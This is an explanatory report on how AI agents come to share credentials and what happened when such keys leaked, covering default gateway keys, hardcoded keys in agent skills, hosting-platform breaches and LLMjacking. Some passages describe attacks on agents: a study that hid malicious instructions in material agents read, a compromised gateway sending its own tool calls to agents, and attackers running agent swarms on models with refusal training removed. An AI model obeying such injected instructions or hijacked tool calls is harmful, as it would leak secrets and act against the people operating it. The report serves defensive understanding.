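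Keys are harder to check than passwords. EN 18031-1 also has the assessor compare two units to test whether preinstalled keys are unique, but CEN-CENELEC warns that this is not always possible because many keys are inaccessible. The standard has no functional test for the process that generates keys, partly because outside suppliers often write that software and are unlikely to share the details. These difficulties may help explain why lawmakers started with passwords.

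Comparing two units can also miss a serious flaw. Suppose a faulty process produces only k different keys, each equally likely. The chance that two units have the same key is then

P = 1/k

If every unit has the same key, the test always finds the problem. The IBM management cards that Heninger and colleagues studied had 36 possible keys, so comparing two cards would find a match only about 3% of the time. Comparing ten would raise the chance to about 75%. An assessor could do better by checking whether the public keys share a prime factor, but the standard only requires confirming that the keys differ.

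A password ban also costs makers little. They can print a random password on a sticker or have the device ask for a new one at set-up. CEN-CENELEC gives both as examples. One design can serve several markets. The *Long List of Security Requirements* from METI, Japan's economy ministry, matches the unique-password rule to texts from the UK, Singapore and the US, and to a Japanese ordinance on terminal equipment. A maker that changes its production line for one of these markets may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere, including in countries without a law.

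Such spillover would matter because many of Mirai's infections were in countries such as Brazil and Vietnam, where a law that changed only the devices sold in California or Britain would have had no effect. The botnet studies described earlier give no figures for how often makers extend a password change to other countries.

A ban on selling new devices with default passwords does nothing for devices already in use, and people replace routers slowly, so the problem can last a long time. A broader law on new products would have the same limit, so this is not a reason to leave out the password rule. Old devices need other measures, such as automatic updates or action by internet providers. Deutsche Telekom's rapid patching of its customers' routers in 2016 showed that this can work where a company controls the update system.

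The objection that attackers move to other flaws is stronger. The UK password rule restricts the passwords a product uses but does not require it to have one, so the debugging service that exposed many of Kimwolf's TV boxes would not have broken the rule. An ETSI provision requires a login before anyone can make security-relevant changes over the network, but the UK did not make it binding. The UK regulations also do not require makers to fix the software flaws that Aisuru exploits, only to publish how long updates will continue.

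Banning default passwords still removes one of the easiest attacks, since Mirai's operators needed only a short list of logins. Exploiting a software flaw takes more work, because an attacker first has to find the flaw or learn of it, and a patch can fix it. It is unclear how much this extra work protects people, because the botnets of 2025 and 2026 grew larger than Mirai even though they seem to rely much less on default logins.

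Makers can also declare compliance without achieving it. In the UK, the manufacturer declares its own compliance and needs no outside test, according to *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*, a guide from the cross-border Irish trade body InterTradeIreland. A false declaration could go unnoticed unless somebody examined the product. Under EN 18031-1, the assessor compares the factory passwords with the maker's own description of how it creates them, and the product passes if there is no evidence of a difference. These procedures don't show how common false declarations are. A sceptical buyer can at least catch a false declaration about passwords, whereas finding a key hidden in the firmware takes an expert.

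The manufacturers who spoke to Pivot Point Security showed a different kind of paper compliance. They had read SB-327 as requiring only a unique password, although its general duty is broader. A precise rule inside a vague law can become the only part that companies act on. The consultancy does not name the manufacturers or say how many there were, so the example does not show how common this is.

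## How do AI agents come to share secrets?

AI agents usually share secrets because sharing is the quickest way to get the agents working. A developer copies a key from a setup guide, gives every instance the same settings, or installs an add-on that still contains its author's key. Companies also give their keys to suppliers so that they do not have to run the tools themselves. Shared secrets are harder to replace later because they have spread to many places.

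### The example key in a setup guide

A setup guide has to show a key in its examples, and the easiest choice is one that works as printed. An earlier version of the *Gateway Quickstart* for LiteLLM, an AI gateway, used "sk-1234" in both the configuration file and the first test request. A developer who pasted both got an answer from the model straight away, but changing the key in only one place would have caused an error.

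The example key was a placeholder for the master key, the gateway's administrator credential. In February 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and tested how many still used the example. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example key or required no login at all. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), 191 of these had no master key and would have accepted anything, and the rest still had the example key.

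So 103 gateways, or 3.4% of the sample, shared a default credential. The other 191 required no login, much like the TV boxes that Kimwolf's operators entered through an unprotected debugging service. A ban on default credentials would have covered only the 103, unless it also required a login.

The scan left out gateways on private networks, which may be better or worse protected. It may have included honeypots, which are decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. A decoy may be set up to accept the example key, which would make the share look too high.

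Wiz's second scan, in August, can't be compared with its first, also because of honeypots. It found more than 85,000 instances, nearly 28 times as many, but Wiz thinks most were honeypots or test systems, so a share calculated from that scan would mainly describe those. In April, Criminal IP, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, searched only LiteLLM's usual port and found more than 2,000 gateways, which is much closer to the February count. Nobody has published a newer figure for how many real gateways accept the example key.

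The master key gives access to far more than one agent's account. Anyone who has it can read every model provider's key on the server, according to The Hacker News. The gateway may also process every prompt and reply and connect to a company's internal tools through MCP. In tests, Wiz used the key to reach the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway, although The Hacker News knew of no attacker who had done this to a real company.

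An attacker who controls a gateway can also gain control of the agents behind it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* showed that a compromised gateway can send its own tool calls to agents such as Claude Code. At the retailer, an attacker with control of the gateway could direct all 1,000 agents to use any of their tools.

Attackers already guess placeholder keys such as "sk-1234", as Mirai's bots guessed factory logins. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that decoy servers logged about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administration pages from 73 internet addresses, and that some of these requests tried such keys.

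### Operator error or unsafe default?

LiteLLM's developers do not regard a missing master key as a flaw in their software. The project pays for reports of strangers reaching data that should be protected, but its *Data Privacy and Security* describes attacks that require a set-up mistake as "explicitly not in scope". The reasoning seems to be that a security flaw is a way around protection the operator has switched on, which a gateway without a master key lacks.

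This view has some merit. In a comment above the example key in an earlier set-up file, LiteLLM called the key a placeholder for local evaluation and told users to choose a long random value before any real use. Operators can change the key without upgrading the software. An operator who read the comment and ignored it bears much of the blame.

But many users may never have seen the comment, because the file also gave a one-line command that downloaded and started the gateway, so they could run the file without opening it. The file set a second placeholder for the "salt key", which LiteLLM uses to encrypt the provider keys that users enter. Changing the salt key makes the stored provider keys unreadable until someone enters them again, so a team that tried out the gateway and then adopted it had a reason to keep the placeholder.

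The software also made the mistake more serious than necessary. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key treated every caller as an administrator, when it could have refused to start.

This affected how the two sides rated another flaw, which let an administrator run code on the gateway. Wiz presented it as a way to take full control of the gateway's software environment. LiteLLM rated it 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a privileged account. Yet the advisory in the vulnerability database OSV, *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), adds that a gateway with no master key set could treat callers as administrators. The rating is reasonable for a well-configured gateway but far too low for one like the 191 in Wiz's sample.

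The project has since changed its defaults. The guide still used the example key on 9 September 2026, but LiteLLM's current *Quickstart* generates a random master key for each installation. The gateway will not start without a master key, or with one known to be unsafe. Password laws for devices require much the same of manufacturers. LiteLLM needed only a short command to generate the key, which weakens the argument that only the operator was responsible.

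A better guide does not change the gateways already running, and other people have copied the practice of publishing a fixed key. Laradock, a collection of ready-made development tools, packages LiteLLM with a fixed default key of its own. In March 2026 the security company Snyk (2026) audited an agent add-on for LiteLLM and found the example key in the add-on's instructions, where an agent setting up a new gateway could copy it. A random master key also does not protect against a malicious update, such as the one that LiteLLM (2026) published through its own release pipeline in October 2026.

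### Settings copied to every instance

Developers keep secrets out of code they may want to publish by storing them in environment variables, which a program reads when it starts. But an operator who starts 1,000 instances from one template gives them all the same settings, including any keys. Giving each instance its own key would require a system that creates 1,000 keys, delivers each to the right instance and cancels it when that instance stops. Many teams don't have such a system when they launch their first agent.

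Programs can also share secrets by reading them from one settings file. LiteLLM and the other services do this in a software project described in *Secrets Management*. The developers keep the file out of the code repository, which prevents accidental publication, but anyone who obtains it has the secrets of every service.

A secret can also end up in a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Operators start many instances from one image, so a key inside it reaches all of them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a search of image collections that companies had accidentally exposed to the internet. The images contained about 23,000 secrets, 15% of which still worked. GitGuardian sells software that finds such secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

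Agents that use MCP have another settings file, which lists the tools an agent can use and how to connect to them. Developers often share this file through a code repository so that colleagues get the same tools. According to GitGuardian, popular set-up guides tell developers to write the key directly into the file, sometimes as part of a database address that includes the username and password. Anyone who copies the file then uses the same key as its author.

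GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, MCP's first full year. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. The others may have been cancelled, or GitGuardian may have had no way to test them. Many of the working secrets gave access to search services, databases, or design and note-taking tools such as Figma and Notion.

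Private repositories probably contain secrets more often than public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It thinks developers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to look. But any colleague, contractor or coding agent with access to a repository can still read the secrets in it.

### Skills that contain their author's key

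A skill is an add-on that gives an agent written instructions for a task, often with code the agent can run. People frequently write a skill for themselves, with their own key in the code, and later publish it without removing the key. Everyone who installs the skill then has the key.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are. They recorded all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled 17,022 of them. They then searched the sample for credential names and formats, and for code that sends credentials to logs, files or the network, and found 3,156 candidates.

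The researchers then ran each candidate skill in an isolated environment with the coding agent Claude Code. They supplied fake credentials with a unique marker to make them recognisable wherever they appeared. They ran each skill three times on a normal task and three times with a malicious instruction hidden in the material it had to read. Of the 1,427 skills that did something suspicious, three of the researchers judged 907 harmless, for example because the skill had to send the key to the service it was made for.

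That left 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) with 1,708 separate issues. The issues in 437 of these skills came from carelessness, and the other 83 skills were malicious. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had about 5,200 affected skills. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

Most of these issues did not involve a key shared by many users. The largest group, 1,007 of the 1,708 issues (59%), came from debug logging, in which a skill prints a credential that its author once wanted to check. This normally leaks the user's own key. The often-quoted figure of 73.5% is debug logging's share of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness.

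Agents truly share a secret when a credential is hardcoded in a skill they use. Chen and colleagues found 249 hardcoded credential issues in 107 skills, about one in 160 of the skills they examined. One skill for collecting data from websites contained its author's login cookies as a default, so other people's agents sent requests under the author's login without those people knowing.

About 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials had signs of AI help in their development history, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude. Chen and colleagues conclude that coding assistants spread the practice. But they don't give the figure for skills without hardcoded credentials, and if it were also about 72%, the assistants would have made no difference.

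After Chen and colleagues reported the problem, repository owners deleted the keys, but the same keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies that don't change when the original does. An owner can make every copy of a key harmless only by cancelling it at the service that issued it. The paper is inconsistent about how many owners acted, giving 107 repositories in one place and 91.6% of cases, or about 98, in another. It also doesn't establish how many of the keys in the forks still worked, because the experiments used fake ones.

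Copying spreads malicious code in the same way. One harmful program reached 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 different skill names.

### Keys inside apps and devices

A phone app or a talking toy that contacts a model provider directly needs a key inside it. The maker could instead keep the key on a server that forwards each customer's requests, but would then have to pay for the server, keep it running for as long as customers use the product, and check who is sending the requests. A prototype with the key inside works the same day, and a small company may sell it as is.

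Every buyer then owns a copy of the key. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Shi and colleagues, who found 84,491 credential leaks in 413,775 mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger phone app). That is about one leak for every five mini-apps, although some will have had several. The count covers all kinds of credentials and is not specific to AI, but it shows that large numbers of secrets end up in software that developers release to the public, despite long-standing advice against this.

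An embedded key is also hard to replace, because every toy needs an update and anyone can extract the new key in the same way.

### One account for several agents

Inside companies, the people who create agents usually cannot issue credentials, as Carleton observed. Someone who wants to try a second agent can ask the security team for a new account and wait, or reuse the first agent's account. The existing account often works immediately because both agents need the same database.

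Software can also lead teams to share secrets. The LiteLLM gateway lets operators give each application a "virtual key" with its own budget and list of permitted models. According to LiteLLM, this requires a database. Without one, the only credential is the administrator's master key, so every agent that uses the gateway has to present it. Spending limits don't work without the database either. A team that skips the database to save time gives each of its agents the power to administer the whole gateway, and a leak from any of them exposes the gateway.

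### Suppliers that keep their customers' keys

Customers store keys with a supplier because the supplier runs the tools for them. A hosted agent that checks a mailbox overnight needs the mailbox token while its owner's computer is off. The owner also doesn't have to install and update a server for each tool.

Smithery, a popular directory of MCP servers, also hosts servers for its users. GitGuardian reports that its researchers found and disclosed a flaw there that exposed a token with far too many permissions. The token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to thousands of customers' keys for hundreds of services. GitGuardian does not report a theft. Even customers who had created a separate key for Smithery depended on that one token, much as Verkada's customers depended on the support staff's login.

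Consultancies collect keys in a less organised way. Their staff hold credentials for the many client systems they work in. GitGuardian linked 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks on public GitHub to developers at 13 consulting firms. Some of these developers had used a client's real credentials in a prototype and stored the prototype in a personal repository.

### How agents make more copies

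Even a key that only one agent uses can be copied to new places as the agent works. Suppose one of the retailer's agents uses a skill that prints an access token while it checks a mailbox. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the developer's screen or in a local log, but agent software captures the printed text and adds it to the context, the text that the model receives with each request. Chen and colleagues found a skill for Google's office tools that printed both the access token and the longer-lived refresh token. Anyone who could talk to the agent could then ask for them.

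Many agents resend the whole conversation every time they call the model. If a token enters the conversation after the third of 20 calls, the remaining 17 requests all send it to the model provider, and a gateway that records full requests stores 17 copies. If the agent also writes a summary of its work to a memory file, the summary may include the token and bring it into a later conversation. When several instances read the same memory, one instance's token can reach all of them, even if the operator gave each instance its own.

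Developers' computers already hold many copies of the same secrets. GitGuardian studied data from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that collected secrets from 6,943 machines where infected JavaScript packages had been installed. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build results and the caches of programming tools.

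The machines were not a random sample, and 59% of them were servers that build and test software automatically. The number of copies is probably an underestimate, because the malware did not reach the folders where agents keep their memory. These folders can also become public. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, including a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

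Owners are reluctant to cancel a key that has been copied many times, because they cannot tell which programs would stop working. GitGuardian thinks this is why many teams do nothing after a leak. It retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### How many keys leak

The largest count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which found 28,649,024 new ones on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

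The number of public commits (saved changes to code) grew by 42.7%, faster than the number of secrets, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian also added many new detectors for AI services during the year, and part of the 81% increase may be keys that its earlier software would have missed or classified differently. New providers still seem to be a weak point. GitHub blocks some kinds of secrets before they become public, but it takes time to add new kinds, and GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

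In 2025, 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. This gap overstates the effect of coding agents. From April, the Claude Code commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, which gave them more room for mistakes, and by December their leak rate had fallen to roughly that of people working alone.

Other researchers have counted only secrets that still worked. In October 2026, Ben Zimmermann published a scan of Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting service, on the blog of MongoDB, a database company that develops one of the two scanners he used. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) explains that the scanners searched the full history of 7.25 million repositories, tested each credential with the service that had issued it, and counted each working one once. They found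 26,400 working credentials. The largest group was 9,473 key pairs for Alibaba's cloud, and at least 6,007 keys, or 23% of the total, were for the AI companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenAI.

Zimmermann gave the affected companies lists of their keys but had no confirmation that they had cancelled any. He did not say when he ran the tests, so some of the keys may have stopped working before he published.

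Luke Marshall ran similar scans of two Western services through a research programme of Truffle Security, which makes the scanner he used. He earned about $19,000 in rewards for reporting what he found. His *Scanning 2.6 million public Bitbucket Cloud repositories for secrets* (2025) and *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets* give the totals in this table.

| Source | Public code searched | What was counted | Result | Per 1,000 repositories |
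|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | GitHub commits made in 2025 | New secrets, working or not | 28.65 million | Not comparable |
| The Hacker News | 7.25 million Gitee repositories | Working credentials | 26,400 | 3.6 |
| Marshall | 5.6 million GitLab repositories | Working secrets | More than 17,000 | 3.0 |
| Marshall | 2.6 million Bitbucket repositories | Working secrets | More than 6,000 | 2.3 |

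The rates for the three smaller services are fairly close, even though Zimmermann used two scanners and Marshall used one. At these rates, a few repositories in every thousand probably expose a working secret, or fewer if some repositories contain several.

None of these scans measures how many agents share a secret. A leaked key may have belonged to a single agent, and a key that 1,000 agents use may never appear in public code. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krause and colleagues in which 30.3% of the developers surveyed had encountered a leak of secrets, but that figure doesn't measure sharing either, and it dates from before most companies used agents.

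GitGuardian comes closer with data from customers who use its product to manage the accounts and keys that software uses. It checked their secrets against a set of rules rather than surveying them. Duplicated secrets made up 15.6% of the violations, and secrets long overdue for replacement made up 60.4%. These are shares of the problems found at companies that had already bought a tool to look for them. They do not measure what proportion of all keys had duplicates, or how many of the duplicates belonged to AI agents.

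## What has happened when shared secrets leaked?

In most of the AI-related leaks that companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into one supplier that held keys for many customers. They then ran AI models at the customers' expense or copied the customers' data. The customers usually had separate keys, but one of the supplier's own credentials could give access to all of them.

### One supplier with tokens for many customers

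Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on company websites and passes promising ones to the sales team. Its owner, Salesloft, held a token for each customer's account at Salesforce, a service where companies keep their customer records. Attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account in the spring of 2025, moved on to Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used them to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations were affected.

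Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the copying began. That ended access through Drift for every customer at once, but the stolen records contained more secrets, because people had pasted passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse. Searching old support requests for secrets takes much longer than cancelling one token, and each victim had to do it separately.

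The attackers did not need to control the chat agent itself. They sent their own requests to Salesforce with Drift's tokens.

In April 2026, attackers breached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, through a connection to another AI product. According to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026), the breach began at Context.ai, a platform that uses AI to automate business tasks. Context.ai held a token for a Vercel employee's Google account. The attackers used this access to get into Vercel's systems and steal a limited amount of data from customers, who may never have heard of Context.ai.

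Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and recorded the end of all repair work on 16 October, almost six months later (Vercel, 2026). The log in its security bulletin has no entries between 24 April and 16 October, so the time elapsed doesn't show how much work the repair took.

Suppliers outside AI have the same weakness. ConnectWise sells software that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers. Attackers broke into its cloud backup service, stole several application credentials and tried them on more than 2,250 companies' cloud accounts, according to a Microsoft disclosure summarised in a Taiwanese business magazine (李, 2026, *91APP、Zeabur為何接連遭駭？*). The number of successful logins may be much lower. Agents add to this older problem because each one needs standing access to several services, so companies issue more of these credentials.

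### One platform that stores many customers' keys

Many developers run their agents on hosting platforms, which store each customer's API keys as environment variables. In October 2026, at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents, according to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* by Read and McCarthy (2026) of the security company Wiz. They had added three more platforms to the list by 3 November. The attackers repeatedly targeted stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models, but Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier behind all the incidents.

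Zeabur, a Taiwanese-founded platform, had two breaches in seven weeks. The company's report, *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026), describes the first. On 27 August an attacker exploited a known flaw in a chat program that a customer was running on a group of shared servers. From there the attacker reached a cache (a temporary data store) that Zeabur used to direct web traffic. The cache also contained customers' and staff members' API keys for Zeabur itself, and the attacker tested them in bulk until they found one that belonged to an administrator.

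These keys were of an old type that Zeabur was already phasing out. They had no expiry date and no limit on what their holder could do. The administrator's key gave access to the settings of an internal service, which contained the highest-level key to Zeabur's Amazon cloud account. The attacker was using that key about three hours and twelve minutes after the first suspicious request. The attacker then used a maintenance program to get into the main database and read customers' environment variables in bulk.

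Zeabur's monitoring did not detect any of this. The company learned of the breach from a report of key abuse at 02:34 UTC on 28 August, 24 hours after the attacker's first request. It notified affected users about six hours later, but it had misjudged how far the attacker had got, so it sent a second notice that afternoon. Customers who relied on the first notice would have replaced too few keys.

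By then the theft had already caused sudden increases in some customers' bills from Anthropic, xAI and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, according to user reports cited in 三立新聞網's *金鑰放雲端被竊！台灣AI新創Zeabur創辦人公開道歉、承諾賠償* (2026). Zeabur's founder apologised and promised compensation. To claim it, customers had to open a support ticket and review the provider's usage records with Zeabur.

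After the August breach, Lin wrote that Zeabur had disabled or replaced every internal administrative key. But on 14 October attackers came back with keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for managing groups of servers, which Zeabur had kept unencrypted in a private code repository. 李 reports that the August rotation had not covered these credentials. In one case, keys still worked four months after Zeabur had switched off the service they belonged to.

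The second intrusion lasted more than 16 hours without setting off an alarm, and users again alerted the company. The attackers read about 3.22 million environment variables, or about ten for each account reported in *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts* (Lojo, 2026). Many variables are ordinary settings, such as a region or language, so the number of stolen keys must be lower.

Zeabur's first account of this breach also understated its extent. The company told customers that only its shared servers were affected, then found that the attackers had also entered some of the dedicated servers rented by individual customers (孫, 2026, *Zeabur宣布將停止營運*). On 17 October the founder announced that the platform would close. Dedicated servers began shutting down on 1 December as their rental periods ended, and all services will stop on 31 December.

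Read and McCarthy attribute the closure to the breach. The founder cited security too, along with the burden of maintenance and the investment needed to continue. He also said that AI had slowed the platform's growth by making it easier for people to deploy software themselves. The breaches probably hastened a decision the company might have faced anyway. Customers who lost no keys still have to move their programs elsewhere.

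Railway, a larger platform, noticed its intruder sooner. Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the start of the breach at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, when an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that turn customers' code into running programs. The flaw exposed a credential that these build servers used to log in to other internal systems. Railway had intended the credential only for finishing builds, but the build scheduler also accepted it and let the attacker read other customers' build records, some of which contained environment variables.

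An engineer received an automatic alert at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in, and Railway replaced the credential at 17:28. The company thought it had contained the attack and let customers build software again. But the attacker had also copied Railway's source code, which made it easier to find a second way in. Railway removed the attacker at 09:24 the next morning, about 26 hours after the first exploit.

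Railway estimates that the attacker obtained variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, the accounts in which customers keep their projects. That is up to about 100,000 workspaces, some of which may have lost nothing of value.

The repair affected many more people than the theft. Railway stopped builds twice, cancelled every user's login session and token, and did not restore builds for all customers until late on 22 October. It advised everyone who had registered before 21 October to replace the sensitive keys they had stored there, according to 蕃新聞's *10月資安事件接連曝光 AI金鑰與軟體供應鏈成攻擊焦點* (2026). Programs that were already running kept working. The largest loss linked to the breach is the alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored at Railway. Read and McCarthy repeat this allegation from a social media post.

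Smaller incidents that month followed a similar course. At Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, someone used an internal credential to read environment variables from a few customers' evaluation jobs. Fireworks noticed on 6 October and has found no sign that the intruder reached customers' models or training data. It reminded customers that deleting a key from the platform does not cancel it, 蕃新聞 reports.

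OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, warned that a breach of its web console may have exposed API keys for AI services belonging to 1.4% of its users. It told those users to cancel the keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Some users posted on social media about bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars.

On 30 October the hosting platform Northflank told customers to assume that the intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company as confirming that users had reported misuse of their AI keys. An alert from Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC, engineers looked at it within a minute, and the first protective change followed at 12:02, but customers still had to replace their keys.

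The wave continued into November. Apify runs programs that collect data from websites, which agents can use as tools. Apify's *Security incident* (2026) describes how an intruder used one compromised credential on 9 and 10 November to obtain the credentials of a number of accounts, then entered those accounts. Apify has since begun to store its API tokens only as hashes, which are scrambled values that let it check a token but not recover it. A platform can do this for tokens it issues itself, but not for a customer's OpenAI key, because it has to send OpenAI the full key.

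### One key that opened a release pipeline

A leaked key can also give an attacker control of software that many companies install. This happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, the AI gateway whose published example key some operators had left in place. On 27 May, LiteLLM's staff had accidentally put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository, and the file contained the master key to the company's own installation of Agent Platform, a tool for coordinating agents.

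Staff soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

The agents on the platform had a GitHub token for proposing code changes, a task that needs few permissions. But the token belonged to the organisation owner's account and LiteLLM had not restricted it, so the attacker gained the owner's access to all of the company's repositories. That evening the attacker used this access to steal tokens from two engineers.

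Each LiteLLM release normally needs a second approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could approve a release. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

The malicious version stole credentials from the machines that installed it and let the attacker run commands on them. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the release, so the signature would have looked genuine to users who checked it. An outside researcher reported the attack 26 minutes after the release was published. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, blocked the package about an hour and a quarter later, but infected container images stayed available for almost another hour.

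李 reports Wiz's estimate that users downloaded the malicious version 49,000 times. Probably far fewer organisations were affected, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. But each infected gateway may have held keys for dozens of AI services, so the exposed keys could outnumber the machines.

LiteLLM first suspected that the coding agent Claude Code had sometimes written GitHub tokens into its replies and that logs had preserved them, but its later investigation traced the attack to the master key. Several companies in the October wave are still investigating, and their early accounts may change too.

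### How long the intruders went unnoticed

The table compares the cases for which the companies or reporters have published enough detail. "Reach" is the largest number of parties the leak may have exposed, which can be far more than the number that lost something.

| Incident | What the attacker used | Reach | Time to discovery or response | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Customers' stored tokens | More than 700 organisations | 12 days from first copying to cancellation | Not established here |
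| Zeabur, August 2026 | Administrator key without limits or expiry | No total published | 24 hours | Someone who reported key abuse |
| Zeabur, October 2026 | Cloud keys and server tokens missed in rotation | 321,810 accounts | More than 16 hours | Users |
| Railway, October 2026 | Credential of the build servers | Up to about 100,000 workspaces | 6.5 hours | Railway |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Uncancelled master key | About 49,000 downloads | 11 days from first misuse | An outside researcher |
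| Apify, November 2026 | One compromised credential | "A number of" accounts | One to two days | Apify |

Railway's six and a half hours is the shortest time in the table, but it was long enough for the attacker to take a credential and find other systems that accepted it. At LiteLLM, the attacker had owner-level access for 11 days, and the breach was discovered only after the malicious release was public.

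Zeabur's breaches were discovered because the thieves used the AI keys they stole. Using an AI key creates a usage record and a bill that the key's owner can check. A thief who copied a customer database without using the AI keys might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### What thieves do with AI keys

LLMjacking is the use of stolen keys to run AI models at the owner's expense. Read and McCarthy studied in detail how two companies' keys were misused this way. Most of the earlier traffic on both keys had come from the servers of one of the breached platforms, so Wiz could link the misuse to that breach.

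The first misuse came within 30 minutes of when the platform said the attacker had accessed its credentials. Someone sent a single request with each of the two keys during a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. The request specified Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, fell back to Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, with requests on the two keys about a minute apart. These were probably automatic checks that the keys still worked.

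Heavy use of one leaked key began four days after the first test. The thief found out which models the key could reach, then sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. The key worked in Amazon's data centres around the world, which spread the load, so Amazon's traffic limits blocked only about 6% of the requests. The misuse ended after the owner's side dealt with the leak and the key stopped working for the thief.

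The cost of such an episode depends mainly on how much text each request contains. The roughly 720,000 successful requests would have cost $7,200 at an average of one cent each, or $72,000 at ten cents each. OpenCode users reported smaller bills, but they were individual developers, whose accounts often have lower spending limits.

The owner could have prevented nearly all of this during the four quiet days. A warning from the platform within a day of the theft would have left customers time to cancel their keys the day after. But the owner would have had to rely on that warning, because a single successful request from a new address is easy to miss among thousands of legitimate ones.

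Thieves can make money from the keys even if they have no use for AI themselves. Brokers collect stolen keys and sell access to the models they unlock. The buyer sends requests to the broker, who forwards them with one of the keys and passes back the replies. If an owner cancels a key, the broker can switch to another, and the buyer may not notice. Since somebody else pays for the models, the broker can charge far less than the official price and still make a profit. Read and McCarthy think this market draws more attackers into stealing credentials, because stolen credentials are easy to sell.

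Some buyers may want access to the models for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. This can take a very large number of requests, and model providers try to detect and block customers who do it. Sending the requests through many unrelated companies' keys would help disguise them. OpenCode and CommandCode, another of the breached platforms, attributed their incidents to distillation attempts. Railway believes its attacker planned to sell AI keys to resellers for the same purpose.

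The traffic that Wiz saw fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because seven requests a second could come from a laboratory collecting training data or from a broker with a few thousand ordinary customers. The owner of the key gets the same bill either way. The difference matters more to model providers and governments, some of which have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models.

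Stolen AI keys are therefore worth money even when they give no access to private data. A developer who uses a key only for harmless experiments, and sees little reason to protect it, is still a useful target.

### How attackers use agents to find secrets

An attacker who gets into a company's systems has to recognise each secret, work out what it opens and test it. This used to take a skilled person hours or days. AI agents can read unfamiliar code and settings quickly, and an attacker can run many at once, each following a different lead. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, which makes a command-line tool for developers, reported signs that a "swarm" of agents had attacked them.

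Railway gives the fullest description. Its attacker tried many routes at once while Railway closed them one by one, and the company calls the episode "a contest of agent speed". Once the attacker had a copy of Railway's source code, agents could search it in parallel for further weaknesses. According to Wiz, the attacker used models whose training to refuse harmful requests had been removed, in a set-up similar to ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing systems' defences.

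ARTEX has been used in other attacks. Microsoft reported that a hacking group aligned with China had used it against hundreds of organisations since September, and that some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining high-level cloud access in less than three hours. This group also tried the ConnectWise credentials on 2,250 companies' accounts.

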